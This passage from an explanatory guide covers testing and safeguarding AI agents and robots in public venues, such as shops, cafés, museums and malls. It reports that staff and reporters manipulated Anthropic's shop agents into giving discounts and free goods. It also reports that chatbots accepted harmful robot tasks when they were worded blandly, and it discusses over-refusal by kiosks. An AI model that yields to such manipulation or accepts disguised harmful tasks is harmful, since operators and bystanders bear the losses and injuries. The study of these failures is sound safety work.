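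Anthropic counts requiring the agent to follow set procedures among the most effective changes. The agent had to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

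Several other errors persisted after the upgrade. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to proceed until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

It is impossible to tell from the evidence which remedy improved the agent's behavior, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, while its staff were growing tired of pestering the agent for discounts. The staff were also unusual customers who were keen to make it misbehave. The general public may be less inventive, but reporters at The Wall Street Journal quickly manipulated the agent when they took over testing in their newsroom, according to Vending Times'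 *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that the reporters found creative ways to get free goods.

#### The shops of 2026

Andon Labs has since moved from an office fridge to a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an AI agent called Luna, Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), although Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) follows the founders in describing the shop as run completely by AI. Luna decides on products, prices and hiring. One result was an order for too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

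A better-documented example comes from a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of its agent Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. Each decision makes some sense, since cafés serve eggs and canned food keeps. The baristas caught the problem with the eggs because they knew the kitchen, but only after Mona had ordered them. These are anecdotes the company chose to tell, and they don't include an error rate.

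### Language models that choose a robot's actions

A robot can also use a language model to decide what to do with its wheels and arms. One method, SayCan, starts with a fixed list of actions that the robot can perform. For each action, it multiplies two probabilities:

score = P(the robot can complete the action now) × P(the action suits the instruction)

The language model calculates the second probability, which is how likely the action's description is to come after the instruction. The robot performs the action with the highest score.

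Suppose a visitor in a wheelchair asks a museum robot to show the way upstairs. The model gives "go to the lift" 0.6 and "go to the stairs" 0.3. A crowd is blocking the corridor to the lift, so the robot has only a 0.2 chance of getting there, compared with 0.9 for the stairs. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.12 for the lift and 0.27 for the stairs, so the robot leads the visitor to the stairs. Both estimates may be accurate, but neither measures whether the action would be acceptable to this person.

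#### Decisions about people

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested how such a system behaves when it knows something about the people around it. They wrote 16 short tasks, such as choosing a facial expression or deciding which of two museum visitors to approach first. They inserted descriptions of people, including "a blind person" and "a German person", and recorded the probability that two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, assigned to each option.

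The models made different choices depending on how a person was described. GPT-3.5 was most likely to choose a sad expression for blind and paralysed people, but a happy or surprised one for most others. Mistral was most likely to choose disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people. In the museum task, GPT-3.5's probability of approaching a visitor was on average 0.38 higher for British, American or Australian visitors than for those of other nationalities. It also predicted that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although the two words refer to the same people. That difference suggests that the model was reproducing associations with particular words. It also means that a test using only one polite term can miss a failure that another term would trigger.

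These results depend on the prompt including personal characteristics. A museum has no reason to tell its robot a visitor's religion, but such details can get into the prompt without the operator adding them, for example through a camera system's description of a scene or a request to "help the Chinese customer".

#### Harmful instructions

In a second experiment, the team asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot. The researchers considered four of the 31 harmful tasks impossible, such as picking out criminals by their appearance. Each chatbot rated the tasks twice, once for difficulty alone and once for difficulty and acceptability.

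| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible (both rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

All four chatbots accepted an instruction to take away people's mobility aids. The wording of a task had a large effect on whether they accepted it. All of them rejected a task called "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A safeguard that reacts to alarming words will miss harmful acts described in ordinary language.

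Azeem and colleagues call a model unsafe after a single failure, as an engineer would ground a new aircraft after one critical part broke. That rule is sensible for a robot that accepts any command from anyone. It is less convincing for the feasibility ratings in the middle column, because a chatbot that calls a theft "feasible" may be right that a robot could carry it out. Rating an act acceptable is closer to approving it, and in those ratings the gap between one failure and ten is considerable, although each figure comes from a single run.

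The counts are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are several generations newer. OpenAI has also withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 used for the decisions about people, so nobody can repeat that part of the study. The weakness with ordinary wording may have persisted in later models. Anthropic's onion contract involved models from 2025, and the employee described the deal without naming the law against it. But that is one anecdote, and many human shopkeepers would not have known the law either.

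The study used no physical robot, although King's College London's announcement of the published version, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), refers to prompting "the robots". A complete robot might be safer than the chatbots, because other software could block a dangerous movement. It might also be less safe, because the researchers told the chatbots to assume accurate descriptions of the surroundings, which real cameras and microphones often fail to deliver. The team's main recommendation is that a language model should not be the only thing controlling a robot, and that developers should consider limiting robots to settings and tasks in which they have tested them. This recommendation applies whether a complete robot is more or less safe than the chatbots.

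### Limits on replies and actions

#### Approved sources

Developers can reduce invented answers by having the system search a set of approved documents, pass the relevant extract to the language model and instruct it to answer only from that extract. This helps when the documents contain the answer and the search finds it. The model can still misread the extract or add to it, and an outdated document leads to an outdated answer. For prices, opening times and platform numbers, a safer method is to have ordinary software copy the value from a database into a fixed sentence, so that the model never generates the figure.

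Wrong replies can cost operators money. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which was not the airline's policy. According to The Conversation, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ruled for the passenger.

#### Restricted topics and refusal

An AI system may respond to requests unrelated to its job, such as a request for a poem at a train ticket kiosk. In January 2024, a customer who could not find his parcel got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. Developers can add a filter that checks each question and reply and allows only certain subjects, but the filter also makes mistakes. In a museum of war or medicine, a strict filter will block discussion of exhibits about killing or anatomy.

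A system that cannot find an answer should say so and direct the visitor to someone who can help. Developers have to choose a threshold for this too. Suppose visitors ask a kiosk 1,000 questions, 100 of which its sources cannot answer. If it correctly declines 90 of those and wrongly declines 5% of the other 900, it may invent answers to 10 questions and will needlessly refuse 45. One in three refusals is then a mistake, and staff at the information desk may start to think the kiosk is useless. Loosening the threshold would reduce needless refusals but let more invented answers through.

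#### Checks on quantities, prices and movements

Simple rules in ordinary code can catch errors that a language model misses. A limit of 20 per item would stop an order for 18,000 cups of water. A rule against pricing below cost would have kept Anthropic's AI shopkeeper from selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Such rules still apply when a customer persuades the model to ignore its instructions.

But the rule covers only what its author thought of. Any sensible limit on order size will miss a mistaken order for two coffees instead of one, and will block a teacher's legitimate order for 30 pupils. A restriction can also shift a problem elsewhere. Under the chief executive agent in Project Vend, discounts fell while refunds and store credits rose. A rule on the total value given away would have been harder to get round than one on discounts alone.

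For a robot, the equivalent is a short list of permitted actions, with separate software that enforces limits on speed, force and distance. The model can still choose the wrong action, but only from that list. This is much safer than letting the model control the motors directly, though a permitted action such as a kick is still dangerous when a child is within reach.

#### Human approval

A person can approve actions that are costly or hard to undo, as happened with purchases in Project Vend. This is too slow for ordinary conversation, as the transit team's delays showed, so the system has to select which cases to send to a person. If a café kiosk takes 300 orders a day and flags 2% of them, a staff member reviews six. If it flags 30%, that person gets 90 requests on top of their normal work and will probably start approving them without reading them.

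The approver also needs to know something that the model does not. The baristas in Stockholm could judge an order for eggs because they knew there was no stove, but a manager in another city might have approved it. Using a second model as the approver is cheaper, but a copy of the first model is likely to accept many of the same mistakes.

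## How errors spread and why they go uncorrected

A system can fail often even if every part of it passes its own test. Consider an exchange with five stages: detecting the visitor, turning speech into text, deciding that the visitor has finished, choosing a reply and delivering it. Suppose each stage succeeds 97% of the time, and a failure in one stage makes a failure in another no more likely. The chance that all five succeed is

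0.97<sup>5</sup> ≈ 86%

So about one exchange in seven goes wrong. Ordering a meal might take six exchanges, and the chance that all six go well is 0.97<sup>30</sup>, or about 40%.

Perfecting one stage would still leave the system unreliable. If speech recognition never failed and the other four stages stayed at 97%, six exchanges in a row would succeed 48% of the time. A 90% success rate would require each of the five stages to fail only about once in 285 uses, compared with once in 33 now.

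The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every failure as final. If the system or the visitor corrected half of the failed exchanges, all six exchanges in a row would succeed 64% of the time. This would help more than perfect speech recognition because a correction can fix a failure from any stage, although someone has to notice the failure first.

### One cause, several failures

Failures in a public hall are rarely independent. A crowd makes noise, blocks the camera's view, delays the end-of-turn detector and drowns out the reply. If each stage succeeds 99% of the time when the hall is quiet and 89% when it is crowded, and one visitor in five comes when it is crowded, the average for each stage is still 97%.

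| | Quiet hall | Crowded hall | All visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage succeeds | 99% | 89% | 97% |
| One exchange succeeds | 95% | 56% | 87% |
| Six in a row succeed | 74% | 3% | 60% |

The overall result is better than 40% because the failures now fall on the same few visitors, for whom the system is nearly useless. An engineer who tested only in a quiet room would expect 74%, but the system would perform worst when the most people were watching.

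The same conditions that make a robot fail can also keep staff from helping. *Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that served free coffee for five weeks in the bistro of an over-50s housing complex in Stockton, England. Staff said that at lunchtime people could hardly hear the robot, and it seemed to struggle to hear them. One resident came to the bistro only for lunch, when the staff were too busy to help. If a robot failed to hear 10% of requests and staff were too busy to help 10% of the time, independent failures would leave 1% of requests without help. If the lunch rush caused both problems, the figure could be as high as 10%.

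Errors also pass from one stage to the next. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter present except to restock it. Once, the arm dropped a coffee capsule on the floor but carried out the remaining movements as planned. It moved as if putting the capsule into the machine, closed the lid and brewed the customer a cup of hot water.

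### Why the system does not detect its own failures

The arm had no check that the capsule was in place. Conversation software can miss errors too, because a language model can reply fluently to a wrong transcript. The reply "I love you, too" at the university panel contained nothing that software could have flagged as an error.

Many speech recognisers give each result a confidence score, which estimates how likely the words are to match the sound. A clear remark from a bystander can score 0.98 and still have nothing to do with the visitor's question. The score also doesn't measure whether the system's reply was true, whether it answered the question or whether the visitor heard it. Developers can set the system to ask again when confidence is low, but this won't catch any of these failures.

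A robot in an Osaka shopping mall could detect even less. In *What Drives You to Interact?*, Koike, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) placed Sota, a tabletop robot that used a language model to chat and give directions, beside the mall's map for two days. Of 163 conversations, 110 contained a failure. The team counted 81 cases of overlapping speech or poor timing, 52 system errors, 18 wrong routes and 11 replies to speech that was not a request. The robot could detect only a failure to produce its own speech, for example because of a network fault. It gave all 18 wrong routes without indicating that anything was wrong.

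A robot's speech can fail without its software detecting the problem. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking coffee robot at Johns Hopkins University that received 148 orders over 12 days. On two days, a customer turned off the loudspeaker below the counter and left it off. The software continued to recognise speech, generate replies and log them as spoken, although nobody could hear them. Using a microphone to check for the robot's own voice would have revealed the problem, but RoboCafé muted its microphone while speaking.

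The same robot often failed to recognise returning customers. It identified them by the email address they typed, and it missed 24 of 40 return visits because the address was new or mistyped. One regular typed different gibberish each time, so the robot greeted them as a stranger on every visit. The software treated each missed visit as a normal first order. Face recognition might have identified more of these customers, but the team chose not to store people's faces in a public place.

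### Detecting failure from people's reactions

People often frown, laugh or repeat themselves when a robot makes a mistake, so researchers have tried to detect failures, whatever their cause, from people's faces, voices and movements.

The ERR@HRI 2.0 challenge of 2025 tested this on the 16 hours of one-to-one conversations described earlier. Cao and colleagues gave the teams 581 measurements instead of the recordings. These covered facial muscle movements, head position, tone of voice and speech, including a speech recogniser's confidence. One task was to detect errors in which the robot departed from its design, like the 414 already mentioned. The other was to detect moments when the user tried to correct the robot, of which the annotators had marked 224.

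The organisers built a simple detector for each task as a baseline for the teams to beat. Each was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, and it examined three seconds at a time. They tested the detectors on 20 sessions with five people whose data they had kept out of the training set. The published scores imply these counts:

| Task | Errors in test | Detected | False alarms |
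|---|---|---|---|
| Robot departs from its design | 86 | 34 | 163 |
| User tries to correct the robot | 31 | 9 | 97 |

The first detector missed most of the robot's errors, and five out of six of its alarms were false. If the test sessions were of average length, it raised a false alarm about every 70 seconds, which is too often for a robot to apologise each time. Its accuracy was 83%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 89%, because only about 11% of the three-second windows contained an error.

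Two teams beat both baselines, but the paper describing the challenge does not give their scores, so the approach may work better than it appears from the table. But each participant sat alone with the machine, which is an easier setting than a hallway.

The 2026 edition was harder because it used ordinary webcam video. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), teams had to judge from a viewer's face whether the video the viewer was watching showed a failure, usually by a robot or another person. The baseline's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to failures and normal scenes, was 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another task was to predict whether a viewer expected a scene to go badly, using clips of about two seconds filmed before the viewer saw how it ended. Given one clip of a viewer who expected a bad outcome and one of a viewer who didn't, the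 baseline would tell which was which about 56% of the time.

Three teams beat a baseline in at least one task. These results are probably a poor guide to how a visitor reacts when their own order goes wrong, because the people in the clips were watching strangers' problems on a screen. Good examples are also scarce. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, who entered the first challenge in 2024, blamed much of their trouble on the small number of recordings, the rarity of errors and the coarse labels.

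#### What people did in the hallway

In the hallway study, Stiber and colleagues recorded 39 visits by 49 people and 43 errors, 42 of which drew a visible reaction. (The team had programmed some errors to occur at random, so the number of errors does not reflect a natural failure rate.) But people behaved in much the same way when nothing was wrong, which made it difficult to tell from their reactions when an error had occurred.

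| Behaviour | In response to errors (% of 43 errors) | At other times (% of 39 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Physically helping the robot | 44 | 0 |

Smiles were more concentrated around errors than the table's columns suggest, because a visit lasted more than five minutes and a first reaction about nine seconds. Even so, a detector that treated every smile as a sign of failure would have raised a false alarm in most visits.

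Phones made faces harder to read and sometimes covered them. People filmed the robot in 44% of visits and used their phones in other ways in 38%. Some reacted to correct behaviour as if it were an error, such as when the arm took two cups to protect their hands from the heat. Returning customers also reacted when a step that had failed before went well. Reactions to errors came an average of nearly 19 seconds after the error first became visible, with wide variation, so many would have come too late to prevent the next mistake.

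Groups gave more useful information than people on their own, but also more distraction. They made informative remarks on 96% of the errors they saw, compared with 15% for people alone. One person explained that the machine had probably not pressed hard enough to pierce the capsule, which is almost an instruction for fixing it. But groups also said about four irrelevant sentences a minute, while people alone said almost none. Human annotators picked out the useful remarks afterwards, using the video to work out what people meant by "it" and "there", but the robot would have had to do this immediately.

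Grimaces and physical help look more promising, since annotators saw them only during errors. The robot already had a camera that paused the arm when a hand entered its workspace, so an unexpected hand could also have been treated as a sign of an error, although some people would only be playing. Repeated questions are also easy to detect, because software can find them in the transcript without interpreting anyone's face.

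### How people change the interaction

A system's designers usually have a particular user in mind, such as someone who wants directions and listens to the answer. Koike and colleagues watched video of 232 groups who stopped at the mall robot and judged that only about 28% had come for directions. About 30% were testing what the robot could do, 37% were curious about the robot itself, and 12% were mostly adults introducing it to a child. Some groups had more than one motive.

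These motives affect what counts as a failure. Testers asked the way to places they did not intend to visit, or asked questions such as "Where is my boss?" Once the route appeared, they often walked in the opposite direction. A log would record a success if it counted completed routes and a failure if it tracked where people went, and neither would be quite right. Of the 85 curious groups, 51 never spoke to the robot. Adults who brought children often spoke to the child in front of the robot, which could not tell those remarks from instructions meant for it.

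Of the 65 groups that wanted directions, 25 had a conversation without any problem. This is the fairest measure of how well the robot did its job, and it is still a poor result. The researchers inferred the groups' motives from their behaviour, so the 65 may include a few that were only testing the robot.

RoboCafé had similar trouble with groups. Its software was designed for one customer per order, but 46% of orders came from people who were with others. The robot answered a median of eight remarks per group order, compared with two when a person ordered alone, and it could not identify who had made each remark. One day, five friends placed five orders in 16 minutes. The software started a new conversation for each order, although one of the friends stayed for three of the others' orders.

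Some people deliberately obstruct robots. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, a study by Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues presented in 2015, describes children who persistently blocked a robot, insulted it and at times kicked or punched it. The team built a statistical model of when such abuse occurs and combined it with a pedestrian simulation to help the robot get away. Robots were much simpler then, but language models do not solve this problem. A child standing in front of a robot can keep it from reaching its destination even when its obstacle sensor and brakes work perfectly.

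People also lose interest. The robot in the housing complex served 44 coffees to 32 people, and 23 of them used it only once, although its designers had built it for repeated visits. Unreliability was one likely reason, but a staff member said it was also quicker to make your own coffee, and some residents rarely drank any. The team completed only seven exit interviews, two of them with staff, so it can't say how much each reason mattered. Because few people return, a system often has only one chance to recover from an error. One resident tried the robot once and got no coffee because it could not hear them.

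### What works as a repair

#### Asking again

Repeating a request is the easiest repair, and it often works when the problem was timing. Going by the percentages from the mall, about 60 groups tried to repair a failed conversation, mostly by waiting for the robot to finish or by speaking again, and 44 of them got a reasonable answer. Another 39 gave up without trying. These counts leave out 11 conversations that several people kept interrupting. The success rate of nearly three-quarters probably overstates how well repair works in general, because 88% of the problems in the repaired conversations were overlaps, which are easy to fix. Even so, one man asked for McDonald's three times while the robot was talking, then walked away.

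Asking visitors to repeat a request works poorly when the cause of the error persists. If a recogniser fails on 20% of requests and a second attempt is independent of the first, only 4% will fail twice, but if the cause is the visitor's accent, nearly all of the 20% may fail again. A barista robot had this problem on an international student campus. *Challenges of a Real-World HRI Study with Non-Native English Speakers* (2020) identifies failures to recognise foreign accents as the most important problem in the robot's five days of use. The paper argues that personalised service can make up for the bad experience, but remembering a customer's usual order does not help a newcomer place a first order.

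Repetition also frustrates people. In Stockton the robot often repeated itself, and residents would say it didn't matter and leave. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) staged failures with a robotic hospital supply trolley controlled by a hidden person. The 41 participants became less confused but more frustrated as the failures continued. After one failed repetition, a system should probably offer another way to continue instead of asking a third time.

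#### Confirming

A confirmation question can catch a mistake before it has consequences. The Stockton team's earlier coffee robot, described in *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), confirmed each request after taking the order. The argument for confirming orders is based more on arithmetic than on field evidence. If 100 of 1,000 orders are wrong, customers reject 80 of those when the machine reads them back, and each confirmation takes five seconds, the machine uses about a minute of customers' time for every error it catches. That is well worth it for a payment or an allergy, but not for directions to the toilets.

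A spoken confirmation can fail for the same reason as a spoken order, so a button is safer. Confirmation also covers only the details in the prompt. One Stockton resident, for example, ordered successfully but removed the cup too early and got nothing.

#### Apologising

When the mall robot detected a speech failure, it apologised, asked the visitor to try again and showed instructions on its screen. One group responded to the apology by laughing and telling the robot it must be tired, but this does not show that they got an answer. System errors made up 44% of the problems in conversations that visitors abandoned and at most 12% in those they rescued. The apology evidently saved few conversations, perhaps because the fault remained when people tried again.

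Participants in the hospital trolley study strongly preferred the robot to recover from errors by speaking rather than by using lights, sounds or a combination. However, the repair people prefer may not be the one that gets them what they need. An apology is most useful when it explains the next step, as in "I can't hear you over the noise. Please use the screen."

#### Offering a touchscreen

A screen avoids the problems that crowd noise, accents and turn-taking cause. People who wanted directions in the mall paid more attention to the display than to the robot. The display also showed the recognised text, and some visitors checked it when a conversation went wrong. Visitors in the Paris museum similarly discovered mishearings on Pepper's tablet.

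The Stockton robot used a tablet for its questionnaires, which created a new obstacle because the text was too small and many residents did not know how to use touch or online forms. Staff suggested that the robot read the questions aloud. Too many choices can also confuse people. The machine offered espresso, cappuccino and macchiato, but staff said most residents knew only black and white coffee. A screen therefore works best with large text, few options and speech available for anyone who cannot read it.

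#### Calling for help

People nearby can solve problems that none of the other repairs can. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, studied Lindsey, a robot that has covered more than 1,300 kilometres in a public museum, and focused on failures that people nearby could help it resolve. People are often willing to help, and in the hallway they physically helped the robot after 44% of errors. But some did the wrong thing, and because the robot could not recognise their help, it carried on and made another mistake. A robot that needs help from the public has to ask for a specific action and check the result.

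Trained staff are more reliable, but helping the robot takes time from their other work. The Stockton robot was meant to give bistro staff more time with residents, but they spent time repeating what it said, helping with the tablet and restarting it. The first start-up instructions left out a step, and a staff member who had never started the robot before did not know what to do when it failed. The robot could alert the researchers and let them repair its software remotely, but one of them had to repair the coffee machine when it broke down in the second week.

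An operator who relies on staff to correct errors as a last resort has to give them time to do so during the busiest hours. If the help button calls the person serving lunch, that person will be too busy to respond just when the microphone fails.

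## Deciding what to test

A team cannot test a robot in every situation it will meet. Suppose a museum wants to test a new guide robot at five noise levels and four light levels, with three crowd sizes, six groups of visitors and ten kinds of request. That makes 3,600 combinations. At three minutes each, testing them all once would take 180 hours, and the team would have only one result for each combination.

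So the team has to choose what to test. It can state the operating conditions, list how people will use and misuse the robot, identify the hazards in those uses and rank them. It then writes a requirement, a test and a pass criterion for each important hazard. The guide robot in the examples that follow is invented. It is 1.3 metres tall and has wheels, two arms and a tablet on its chest. It gives directions, leads visitors to exhibits and answers questions with a language model that runs on a remote server.

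### Writing down the operating conditions

Operating conditions help only if somebody can check them. Nobody can check "normal museum noise", but anyone with a cheap meter can check "up to 70 decibels at the microphone". For the guide robot, the museum might write:

- **Place:** the entrance hall and two galleries, on a dry, level floor, at least two metres from stairs and café tables.
- **Noise and light:** up to 70 decibels of background noise, and 100 to 2,000 lux with no direct sun on the sensors.
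- **Crowd:** up to 15 people within five metres.
- **Users:** visitors of any age and height, standing or in a wheelchair, who speak English or Spanish.
- **Tasks:** directions, guided walks to 12 exhibits and questions about the collection.
- **Staff:** a trained attendant within sight whenever the wheels or arms can move.

The museum should measure the noise in the hall before it settles on these numbers. If the meter reads 76 decibels at noon on a Saturday, the museum has to give the robot a better microphone, have it rely on its tablet at that hour, or switch it off. Some limits are also unrealistic, however they are worded. The museum can keep the robot off a wet floor, but an "adults only" limit would fail immediately because children will be in the hall.

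Each limit also needs a planned response for when conditions exceed it. The robot can measure noise with its microphone and switch to the tablet when it gets too loud, but staff have to watch the size of the crowd. Tape on the floor shows where the robot may operate and gives employees a reason to refuse a request like the one that brought Haidilao's dancing robot too close to a table.

### Listing uses and misuses

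The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the manufacturer's instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A child hugging the guide robot fits this definition, so the manufacturer must design for it even if the manual forbids hugging.

The team can find many misuses by spending a day in the hall before the robot arrives and by asking the guards and cleaners what visitors do to the existing exhibits. Other misuses are known from earlier deployments: visitors to a church picked up a microphone, thinking it was a button, a customer at a university switched off a robot's loudspeaker, and people in an Osaka mall asked for directions to places they didn't intend to visit. The tests should also cover staff, because someone will push the robot aside for an evening reception, and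 someone will have to start it without having done so before.

The team then writes each use as a series of steps. For a request for directions, these might be:

1. The visitor asks where the dinosaurs are.
2. The robot shows "Dinosaurs" on its tablet, and the visitor confirms.
3. The robot checks that nobody is within reach of its arm.
4. It points towards the gallery.
5. It describes the route.
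6. It lowers its arm.

### Searching for hazards with guide words

Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability (HAZOP) studies. A group goes through the design of a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, higher pressure or reverse flow. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, asks the same kind of question about each step of an encounter between a person and a robot.

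UML, the Unified Modelling Language, is a standard notation for drawing software designs. The analyst uses it to describe each use in two ways. A use case records what must be true before, during and after the task, such as "nobody is within reach of the arm". A sequence diagram shows, in order, the messages between the person and the robot, such as a spoken question, a touch on the screen or a gesture.

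The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Take one condition or message, such as "the robot points towards the gallery".
2. Take one aspect of it, such as its timing, its content or the person it is meant for.
3. Combine that aspect with each guide word, and drop the combinations that make no sense.
4. For each remaining deviation, write down its effect on the task and on people, how severe that effect is, what might cause it and what would prevent it.
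5. Collect the effects on people into one list of hazards, because many deviations lead to the same harm.

Here are some results for step 4 of the request for directions, in which the robot points:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | The arm stays down | The visitor hears "over there" and has to guess |
| Early | The arm rises before the robot has checked the space | It hits somebody standing close |
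| Late | The arm rises several seconds after the check | It hits a child who has stepped in since |
| More | The arm swings faster or further than planned | The blow is harder, or reaches somebody outside the checked space |
| Less | The arm stops halfway | The visitor walks to the wrong door |
| As well as | The robot points while its tablet shows a list | The arm hits the person scrolling |
| Other than | The robot answers somebody else's question | The visitor goes to the wrong gallery |

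The "late" row changes the design, because the robot has to keep checking while its arm moves rather than only once before the gesture. The "as well as" row describes what happened in the conference foyer, where a robot's arm hit a visitor who was reading its tablet.

Guide words also apply to the visitor's steps. With "no", nobody asks anything, but the robot responds to the sound of a dropped tray. With "part of", the visitor pauses halfway through the question and the robot replies to the first half. With "other than", the question comes from the next person in the queue. None of these deviations requires a broken component, so a part-by-part analysis of the robot would probably miss them.

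The work is tedious. If each of the six steps gives 12 deviations worth discussing, at five minutes each, analyzing this one use takes six hours, and twenty uses would take 120. A small team might reserve the full analysis for uses in which the robot moves near people, and go through the others more quickly. LAAS, Guiochet's laboratory in France, no longer supports its own software tool for the method, but a spreadsheet will do.

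#### What the method misses

Guiochet tried the method on three robots and compared it with a preliminary hazard analysis, which looks for dangers early in a project without going through every message. This is reasonable evidence that the method is practical, though it comes from the method's developer. Guiochet also says that the method requires expertise and can't find every hazard, so a museum's staff might find fewer hazards on their own.

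The method predictably misses conditions in the surroundings, such as light, because they are not part of any message. It also misses what Guiochet calls "machine" hazards, which come from the equipment itself, such as a battery that catches fire. The team can go through a separate list for each. For the surroundings, it can ask how low sun, rain, glass doors, a wet floor and a full hall would affect each use. A heavy crowd can also cause problems over time, as it did for the team whose robot overheated in a university rotunda.

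The method is also weak on a language model's replies. The "other than" row covers any wrong answer, so an invented ticket price, an insult and a route that a wheelchair user can't take all fall under the same row. For replies, it is more productive to have people try to provoke bad answers and sort the results.

### Ranking the hazards

Teams usually rank hazards by severity and likelihood. Guiochet notes that the likelihood is often impossible to obtain, and a robot that hasn't launched has no record of public use to estimate it from. A rough calculation is still better than a word such as "unlikely". Suppose the museum's guide robot makes 600 gestures a day, somebody is within reach during 5% of them, and its sensors miss one such person in a hundred. That is 600 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.3 blows a day, or about nine a month, even though each gesture is very unlikely to hit anyone.

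A good rule is to test every hazard that could cause a serious injury, however rare it seems, and to use likelihood only to choose among the milder ones. This works better than rating severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying them, as some teams do. Under that method, a serious burn that the team considers very rare (5 × 1) gets the same score as an awkward pause that happens daily (1 × 5).

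The team also has to decide what counts as harm. The Machinery Regulation defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health. A museum that used only this definition would give almost no weight to an insulting reply and none to a wrong answer about ticket prices, so it needs a second scale for offence, lost money and wasted time.

Ranking also shows where to change the design before testing. The European Union requires manufacturers to remove a hazard if they can, then protect people from whatever remains, and only then warn them about it. For the pointing arm, the first step is to check whether an arrow on the tablet could replace the gesture. If the museum wants to keep the gesture, the next step is to use a light, slow arm and a sensor. The last step is a sign telling visitors to keep back, which won't help a four-year-old who can't read it.

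### From hazard to pass criterion

The requirement "The robot must be safe around children" is too vague to test. "The robot stops before it touches a person of any height" is closer to testable, because a tester can set up a child-sized dummy and see what happens. The team should then add a pass criterion with specific numbers, and set them before the first trial, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the robot achieved.

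The values in this table are illustrative, and another museum would need different ones. The rarer the failure a museum wants to rule out, the more trials it would need to run for each row.

| Part | Hazard | Requirement | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Mishears an exhibit's name and sends the visitor the wrong way | Visitor confirms the destination first | 30 people of varied ages and accents each ask for 10 exhibits at 70 decibels | At least 90% right overall and 80% in every group; no directions before confirmation |
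| Hearing | Answers noise or a bystander | Responds only to a person in front of it | Play one hour of recorded hall sound with nobody at the robot | At most two spoken replies; no movement |
| Sight | Drives into a child or wheelchair user | Stops before contact with a person of any height | Move child-sized and seated dummies towards it from eight directions in bright, normal and dim light | Stops at least 30 centimetres away every time |
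| Movement | Arm hits somebody using the tablet | Arms stay still while the tablet is in use | Touch the tablet while triggering each of 12 gestures | No arm movement until five seconds after the last touch |
| Movement | Staff can't stop the robot | Any trained employee can stop it at once | Ask five employees, including the newest, to stop it in mid-gesture without warning | All five succeed within five seconds, and nobody has to reach past an arm |
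| Replies | Invents a price, an opening time or safety advice | Takes such facts only from approved sources | Ask 200 questions, half of which the sources can't answer | No invented facts of these kinds; declines at least 90 of the 100 unanswerable questions and at most 5 of the others |
| Replies | Insults or threatens a visitor | Never gives such a reply, whatever the input | Enter 500 hostile, garbled or ambiguous remarks written by people of varied backgrounds | No insult, threat or sexual remark |
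| Network | Loses the server during a guided walk | Stops safely and offers another way to continue | Disconnect the server during speech, a gesture and a walk | No contact or sudden movement; message and map on the tablet within five seconds |

The first row has a separate figure for each group because the average can be good even when one group's result is bad. In the second row, the museum tolerates an occasional stray reply but no stray movement.

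A change that helps the system pass one test can make it fail another. For example, a speech detector strict enough to pass the hour of hall noise may ignore the quiet speakers in the table's first row. The team should therefore repeat the whole table after any change to the software.

### What the safety standards cover

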